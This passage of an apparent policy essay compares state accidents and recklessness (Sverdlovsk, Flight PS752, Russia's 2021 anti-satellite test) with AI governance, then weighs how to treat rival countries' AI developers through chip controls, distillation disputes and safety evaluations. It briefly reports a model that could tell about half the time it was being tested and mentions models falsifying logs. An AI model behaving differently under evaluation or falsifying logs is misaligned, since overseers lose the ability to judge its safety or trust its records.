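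The convention gave other countries little help in proving any of this, because it had no inspectors. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information about laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but a government could leave out any outbreak it wanted to hide. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed before the visits reached Russia's military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the whole convention, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and would expose American defence and commercial secrets.

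Exposure may not have ended the Soviet programme. Yeltsin said that he had ordered it to shut down at once, but according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Russian military hid what remained from the civilian leadership. A president can therefore make a promise in good faith and still be wrong about what his own laboratories are doing.

### Flight PS752, 2020

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American and allied forces, in retaliation for an American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the Americans to hit back, so it placed mobile air-defence units around Tehran, including one near the flight paths from the city's main international airport. Shortly after six, Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from that airport. Within three minutes,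 the unit near the flight paths had fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran attributes this to human error. In its filing in the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), it explained that its forces had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target and fired without the authorisation that military rules required. (ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, is the UN's aviation agency.)

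The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) presents the findings of officials with access to secret intelligence. They accepted much of the Iranian account. They thought the operator had probably failed to align his equipment, an error of 105 degrees by Iran's figures, so that a plane leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be coming from the direction of Iraq. They knew of nothing that contradicted the claim that he had fired without approval, and they found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner.

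But the Canadian team thought the operator could not have made this mistake without much larger failures above him. Officials had put air defences on high alert beside a busy airport, kept the airspace over Tehran open and given airlines no official warning. Eight airliners left the airport between the strike on Iraq and the departure of PS752, and the team thought his commanders had probably missed several chances to notice that his equipment was misaligned. The only precaution Iran took that covered PS752 was to have the military clear each flight before take-off, and the military had cleared this one.

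Whether this was recklessness depends on what the officials in charge believed. The Canadian team found that they had rated the risk of misidentifying a civilian aircraft as "low", on the basis of a badly flawed analysis. If they sincerely trusted that rating, they were negligent, not reckless. Other evidence points towards recklessness. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom alleged in their application to the International Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2023), that Iran had identified a high threat to civil aviation. They also cited General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guard branch that included the air-defence unit, who said his superiors had rejected his request to close the airspace. If that is true, someone with the power to reduce the danger heard a warning and overruled it, much as the officials did in the hospital case. But Hajizadeh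 had an obvious motive to say this, because it shifted blame to his superiors.

In a message at the front of the Canadian findings, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau blamed Iran's "recklessness, incompetence, and wanton disregard for human life", and he repeated these words in a public statement. The team's own summary used milder language, describing risks that officials had "underestimated and not taken seriously". Iran's military prosecutor also spoke of "carelessness and recklessness", but he was blaming the soldiers involved in the launch, whereas Trudeau blamed Iran itself.

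Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane. Hajizadeh later said he had known on the first morning that his forces had probably hit a plane, and that the armed forces' general staff had isolated everyone who knew. Iran admitted the missile strike on 11 January, two days after Trudeau had announced that Canada had intelligence pointing to an Iranian missile. By then bulldozers had cleared the main crash site. An Iranian military court reportedly convicted ten people in 2023 after a closed trial. The longest reported sentence was 13 years, for the commander of the unit that fired.

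The four countries have brought two international cases. The first relies on the Montreal Convention of 1971, which covers "unlawful and intentional" acts against aircraft. They argue that Iran failed to take all practicable measures to prevent such an act and then failed to investigate it fairly. The word "intentional" makes this case difficult. The operator meant to fire, but according to Canada's own findings he probably did not know that he was firing at an airliner. The second relies on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The four countries may not have to prove intent under that provision. Iran denies breaching either treaty.

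More than six years after the crash, the two cases have not moved past preliminary questions. According to PS752 Justice, a website of the victims' families, Iran objected in January 2025 to the ICJ hearing the first case, which suspended the proceedings on whether Iran had broken the treaty. The International Court of Justice (2025) gave the four countries that brought the case until 16 May to respond, and they met the deadline. The second case began before ICAO's governing council, which rejected Iran's objections in March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later, and ICAO paused the case. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reported that the four countries filed their answer to the appeal on 27 March 2026. As of August, PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline* listed no later step in either case.

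In part of its appeal to the International Court of Justice, Iran complained that the four countries had refused to negotiate unless it first admitted breaking the law. ICAO's council found that real attempts at negotiation had failed. Brazil dissented, arguing that demanding an admission of responsibility before talks did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. The four countries' position is understandable after three days of denials, but a government that makes another state accept blame before it will talk may wait years for the information it needs.

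Iran and the United States had a similar dispute after July 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States called it a tragic mistake, while Iran called it a crime and sued at the ICJ. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families 61.8 million dollars without accepting legal liability.

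The Canadian team found that Iran had not shown what it had done to prevent another shootdown. Iran did ground civilian flights after it fired missiles at Israel in October 2024, which suggests it had learned something. Transport Canada describes a Canadian campaign to close gaps that the case exposed in international rules on crash investigations. According to PS752 Justice, ICAO's council has adopted an amendment on investigators' conflicts of interest that takes effect in November 2028.

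### Russia's anti-satellite test, 2021

On 15 November 2021, Russia fired a missile at Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The satellite had orbited slightly above the International Space Station. The station's crew of four Americans, two Russians and a German took shelter in their spacecraft in case a fragment hit it.

Russia must have known that the test would create debris. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and left more than 3,000 trackable pieces, many in orbits that last for decades. Russia's defence ministry disputed the danger, saying that the fragments threatened neither the station nor other satellites. In June 2022, however, the station had to change its orbit to avoid one of them.

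Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said that Russia had "recklessly" conducted the test. Bill Nelson, the head of NASA, also called it reckless and pointed out that Russia had endangered its own cosmonauts. The word fits unusually well because nobody thought that Moscow wanted to hit the station or that the missile had gone off by mistake. Russia said it had to strengthen its military because the United States was building up its own forces in space, which is close to the argument that a rival would otherwise win.

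In April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind and urged other countries to make the same promise. More than thirty did so over the next two years. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to join them. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed a satellite in 2019, abstained. The resolution is not binding and covers only tests in which a missile launched from the Earth's surface or the air destroys a satellite, so countries can still build such missiles and practise firing them at empty space.

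Russia and China objected that the promise did not cover other space weapons, and they preferred their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. They could also point out that the United States gave up little by making the promise, since it depends on satellites more than any other country and had already shown in 2008 that it could shoot one down. It chose a satellite in a very low orbit, so most of the debris soon burned up.

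Russia is not publicly known to have repeated the test. This is weak evidence that criticism changed its behaviour, because Russia had already shown that the missile worked. In 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against putting such weapons in orbit.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the state knew | Label others used | What followed | Did conduct change? | Role of military competition |
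|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Designers had known of the control-rod fault since 1983. | Accident | Treaties on notification and assistance, but no compensation claims | The reactors became safer. Openness improved less clearly. | None in the decision to run the test |
| Sverdlovsk | Officials knew that the programme was illegal. | Treaty violation | Voluntary exchanges of information, but no inspections | Yeltsin ordered the programme closed, but the military hid part of it. | The work was part of the Cold War, but nothing suggests that haste caused the leak. |
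| PS752 | Officials expected an attack and kept the airspace open, but rated the risk to airliners as low. | Recklessness, according to Canada; human error, according to Iran | Two undecided cases and a reform of crash investigations | Iran later grounded flights in a similar crisis. | Officials feared an imminent attack, not falling behind. |
| Anti-satellite test | Russia knew that the test would create debris. | Recklessness | An American pledge and a non-binding UN resolution | No known repeat, but Russia rejected the new rule. | Direct |

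The states took very different lengths of time to admit what had happened. Russia confirmed its satellite test within about a day. The Soviet Union took about three days to admit that there had been an accident at Chernobyl, and Iran took about as long to admit its missile strike. The truth about Sverdlovsk took 13 years to come out. The delay seems to have depended mainly on how much outsiders could find out for themselves. Swedish instruments picked up the radiation from Chernobyl, Canada had intelligence about the missile, and several countries could track the debris from the satellite, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could examine the bodies in Sverdlovsk.

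### What carries over to AI

The same pattern is likely with AI, because the victims of a break-in may have their own records of it, but a failed safety test leaves no trace abroad. Rules modelled on the 1986 notification treaty would apply only when harm had occurred or was likely to spread, so they would not have forced the government in the hospital case to pass on its engineers' warning. An AI version of the treaty would also have to cover faults found in testing, like the one Soviet engineers found in 1983.

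After both Chernobyl and PS752, the state punished people near the bottom for failures that began higher up. A government that had hurried an AI company could just as easily blame the company's engineers or the model. Independent investigators would help prevent this. Canada's team doubted the independence of the Iranian crash investigators because they belonged to the ministry responsible for aviation. A body investigating AI incidents would have the same weakness if it answered to the ministry pressing laboratories to go faster.

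Sverdlovsk shows how a ban can discourage states from reporting accidents. Moscow could not explain the deaths without revealing the weapons programme, so it gave its doctors and neighbouring countries a false story. If a treaty banned training AI models above a certain size, a laboratory that lost control of a banned model would have the same reason to stay silent, just when other countries most needed a warning. Such a treaty would therefore need a lighter penalty for states that reported promptly.

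The anti-satellite resolution is the most useful precedent for a rule that avoids arguments about motive. It calls on all states not to carry out an act that endangers everyone, whatever their reasons. A rule against releasing AI models that have failed their tests would work the same way, but it would be harder to check, because other countries can't see a failed test the way any country with good radar can see a cloud of debris.

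### Where the comparison breaks down

Only the anti-satellite test plainly involved military competition, and even then Russia had no rival about to overtake it if it waited. The United States also pledged to give up a test it no longer needed, whereas a laboratory that pauses its best model gives up the thing it is competing for. The four cases therefore provide little evidence about whether calling a state reckless would slow it down when it thinks that slowing down means losing. That evidence is not encouraging, since the country that the new rule was aimed at voted against it.

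All four cases also involved the state's own plants, laboratories or armed forces, so no government could blame a private company. A government that had pressed an AI developer to hurry could blame the developer. The danger from AI might also last longer. Most of the Russian debris fell out of orbit within a few years, but people can keep copying a released model for as long as it is useful.

The accused state's power may matter as much as how its conduct is labeled. The Soviet Union faced no compensation claim for contaminating much of Europe, and the United States paid for Flight 655 on terms that let it deny liability. Iran, a much weaker country than the United States or China, is defending two cases over PS752.

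## How to treat AI developers in a rival country

Holding the United States or China to account is difficult, but acting against their AI companies is easier. A government can refuse to sell foreign developers chips, bar them from its own companies' models and discourage its researchers from working with theirs. It can also allow the sales and access and encourage researchers to work together, on the view that engineers in both countries face the same safety problems.

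### Suspect, colleague or company

A government can treat a foreign developer as a suspect that works for a hostile state, as a colleague with a shared problem, or as a company to judge by its own record. The table shows what each approach would mean in practice.

| | Suspect | Colleague | Judged by its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Withhold them. | Sell them. | Sell them while the company keeps to agreed safety rules. |
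| Models | Block access and guard against copying. | Sell access and share safety methods. | Serve the company on normal terms and cut it off if it breaks them. |
| Joint testing | Refuse, because tests reveal capabilities. | Let engineers test each other's models. | Have an outside body run the same tests on everyone's models. |
| Incident reports | Spy on the company and share nothing. | Exchange reports freely. | Require the same reports from every company, and count missing ones against it. |
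| Researchers | Discourage visits and joint papers. | Encourage them. | Allow contact on safety, but exclude people who have stolen secrets. |

In the hospital case, a rival government that treated the company as a suspect would already have cut it off, so the government would have had nothing left to withdraw when officials demanded an early release. A government that treated the company as a colleague could have helped its engineers repair the model, but it would have offered the same help whether or not the company waited for the repair before releasing it.

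If chips and access had depended on conduct, the company's managers could have warned the officials that an early release would mean losing both. The officials might have overruled them, and a company that could lose its chips also has a reason to hide a failed test. Still, only this approach would have given the company a reason to resist its own government.

### Chips, blacklists and closed accounts

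American chip controls treat Chinese developers mostly as suspects. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, although the Trump administration has allowed some sales. Chinese developers could get round the rules by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) announced a rule against such rentals in November, days before the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen.

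Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's units. It equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses. The rule also requires a licence to export such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for many buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company.

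The remote-access rule applies to a company because it or its parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. A Chinese developer that publishes every safety test therefore faces the same requirement as one that runs none.

BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Listing is supposed to depend on what an organisation has done. In November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it had added Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. Eight months earlier, at an AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu had signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. Careful testing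 is a separate matter from military ties, and only the alleged ties affected Zhipu's access to American technology.

American developers restrict their own services too. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also asked Congress to tighten chip controls and limit exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (Clark, 2025).

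China has its own restrictions. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers need. The controls covered some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the American chip rules, said in *EMERGENCY POD* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2025) that they "very much mirrored US regulations". China suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce. Its officials also talk about foreign AI much as American officials talk about Chinese AI. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, warned in September 2026 that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

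### The dispute over copied models

American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models to copy their capabilities. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

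OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models. Anthropic later called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said it had never wanted to ban models that anyone can download, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

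Distillation matters for safety because a copy can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards. It may also shrink the leader's lead, which increases risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

The accusation is about conduct, so a government could judge it company by company. But the main evidence is in the American companies' account records, which outsiders can't check unless the companies share them. The ban on Chinese customers also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a Chinese programmer who only wants help with code has to disguise where the account comes from, just as someone copying the model would. A false account is therefore weak evidence of copying, although thousands of accounts sending similar questions would be much stronger evidence.

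### How careful the companies are

To judge developers by their conduct, a government would need comparable evidence from both countries. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with a release in the past year. This is a useful start, but it measures whether developers published results, not how good the tests were, and it has no direct American equivalent.

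The nearest comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers graded companies from several countries on matters such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic received the highest overall grade. The three companies that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The grades depend partly on transparency, so a careful but secretive company could do badly. Even so, the results suggest that a company's nationality is a poor predictor of how it treats safety.

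The countries also differ. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after Asia Society researchers visited China's main AI conference that July, says that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as something regulators require, not as a research priority of their own. It also says that the regulators were more concerned with politically sensitive content than with AI escaping human control. A Chinese company can therefore follow its government's rules closely and still do little about the dangers that most worry foreign governments.

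In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published tests of 15 models from three Chinese companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's testing has identified high risks, but most of the published results do not name the models. Regulators may find anonymous results useful, but a foreign government can't use them to tell a careful company from a careless one.

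Concordia has built something closer to a common test. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its monitoring platform, which began by tracking models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Washington may not be persuaded by a Chinese organisation's grading of American models, and the same goes for Beijing and an American institute, but a poor result from both evaluators would be harder to dismiss.

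Researchers already cooperate more than the chip rules suggest. *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested American models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro alongside Chinese ones such as Qwen3-VL. Most of the team worked in Shanghai, and others worked in Australia and the United States. The Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, both spoke at a 2026 safety forum in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

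Zhou has gone further and suggested that countries explore recognising each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is one possible partner for such work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. But a foreign government could rely on Chinese results only if it could see which models the testers had examined and how.

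### Restricting China while cooperating with it

Many people at American AI companies want international cooperation on the pace of AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories feared that companies could soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

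Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it and then published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which combined cooperation with restrictions on China. He called first for evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company. Developers in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

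Amodei divided cooperation with China into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation.

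The two halves of the plan fit together if a large lead gives American companies time to be careful. Without the restrictions, American officials can argue that any pause would let China catch up. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again combined the two, welcoming the new incident hotline and supporting "holding the line on export controls".

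Chinese officials and state media focused on the restrictions. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of proposing measures to contain China while appearing to be concerned with global safety.

Amodei was open about his aim of keeping China behind, so "pretext" is not quite the right word. He also asked for burdensome limits on American companies, which he wouldn't need if he only wanted an excuse to restrict China. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. But the restrictions would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the published plan has no exemption for careful Chinese developers, so even a company that accepted embedded evaluators would still be unable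 to buy the chips.

The American government makes even less of a connection with safety. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS cited national security and American technological leadership, but did not mention that China's models might be unsafe. Beijing is therefore right that the rule is about competition between states, although BIS doesn't justify it on AI safety grounds.

### Whether a company should answer for its government

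In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei distinguished DeepSeek from the Chinese government. He did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but he supported chip controls because an authoritarian government had power over them. Anthropic takes a similar view in an essay about where the United States and China might stand in 2028, emphasising that Chinese laboratories are under the Chinese state's jurisdiction.

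A company that has done nothing wrong can still pose a risk, because its government could take over its computers or order it to use them for an attack. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. American law also gives the president some power over companies. For example, he can make them put government orders ahead of their other business for national defence.

Concern about what a foreign government might do with computing power is a reason to withhold chips. It is a much weaker reason to refuse incident reports from an AI company in that country or to stop researchers from discussing how models falsify logs, because neither exchange would give the government more computing power. Joint tests are riskier because they can reveal what a model can do, but engineers could limit them to faults and safeguards.

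Blaming a company for its government's racing requires evidence about the company itself. In the hospital case, punishing all the company's staff would also punish the engineers who had given the warning. The managers would deserve some blame if they could have refused to release the model and did not. They would deserve more if they had encouraged the officials' fear of the rival in order to win contracts or lighter regulation.

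American companies would have to pass the same test. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and it may have sincerely believed this. But if a Chinese developer had given its government a similar warning about the United States, many American officials would probably have seen it as encouraging a race. International law rarely attributes a company's acts to its government, so there is little reason to attribute a government's acts to its companies more readily.

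### Whether restrictions make the race safer

Chip controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that computing power was the only major resource for frontier AI in which China meaningfully lagged. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that Huawei's chips had stopped improving as quickly as American ones because Chinese factories could not make the chips' circuits much smaller. McGuire helped design the controls and Chhabra works for Anthropic, so neither is neutral.

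Critics such as Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner. Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030 under different policies. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent American chips through American cloud companies. In its stricter scenario, the United States prevents smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

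| China's own chip production | Looser US controls | Stricter US controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Stricter controls produce a bigger American lead in both rows. But suppose Huang is right, and China's chip production grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under loose ones. The American advantage in 2030 would then be about fivefold either way. Strict controls would still have given the United States a larger lead for a few years before that, which could matter a great deal if AI is about to automate its own development.

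A larger lead also doesn't make a race safer by itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the laggard's enmity, so controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 without affecting enmity, the safety level rises to 0.6. If they also raise enmity to 0.75, the level stays at 0.4, and if they raise it to 1, the level drops to 0.3. Nobody has measured either effect, and the leader would also have to use the extra time on safety.

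The enmity could easily grow. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post, presents the objection that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China's rare-earth controls suggest one answer, although it might have developed them as a bargaining tool anyway.

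The New Indian Express describes another model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. In that model, the way to avoid this outcome is for the laggard to see a catastrophe as more damaging, which cutting its chip supply doesn't achieve. If the model is right, showing Chinese officials what went wrong in American laboratories could do more good than another chip rule. The newspaper's columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

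Export controls have already got in the way of such conversations, as at the 2024 Geneva talks. The Americans could see any mention of the controls as a way to avoid discussing safety. But several people Asia Society met in 2026 argued that the two subjects were connected, because limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing. They also said removing Chinese companies from the blacklist was the goodwill gesture Beijing wanted most.

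The argument about testing is plausible, because a laboratory that is short of chips will be tempted to use them all to catch up. It would be more convincing if the laboratories prioritised safety when they had chips to spare. American officials could find out whether they would by offering Chinese developers computing power for safety tests only, in a data centre where both sides could see what was running. The offer would carry little risk, and a refusal would weaken the Chinese argument.

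### Equal treatment at home

Equal treatment means holding both countries' companies to the same standard, though not necessarily enforcing it in the same way. Washington can order an American company to delay a release, but it has little influence over a Chinese one except by withholding something. If it treated DeepSeek's failing grade as a reason to act, it would also need to act on xAI's, perhaps by requiring outside tests before xAI's next release.

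OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra would be a harder case. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, said that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The testers had not found Astra unsafe, and OpenAI had already paused its largest training run to improve security. But if a Chinese company had released a model after its testers reached the same inconclusive result, American officials would probably have called it reckless. OpenAI's safety policy also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. American officials could hardly criticise a Chinese developer for such a clause while accepting it from an American one.

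Military work raises the same problem. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If helping the military justifies blacklisting Zhipu, Beijing could blacklist all four by the same standard. A government that wants to trade with some of its rival's developers would need a narrower rule, such as one against helping with particular weapons or attacks.

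American companies would also have to report incidents to foreign governments as promptly as Washington would expect Chinese companies to report to it. OpenAI took about four weeks after recording the Medicare breach internally to tell Australia, a US ally. Equal treatment would also require Beijing to name the models in CAICT's tests and let outsiders check them, since it can't ask other countries to judge its companies individually while withholding the evidence needed to do so.

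Holding American companies to a stricter standard would slow them down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States can accept the delay because it has about ten times as much computing power as China. That estimate predates the latest chip rules, and an advantage in chips doesn't translate directly into months of lead. But American officials can't easily argue both that export controls are keeping China well behind and that American companies have no time for another safety test.
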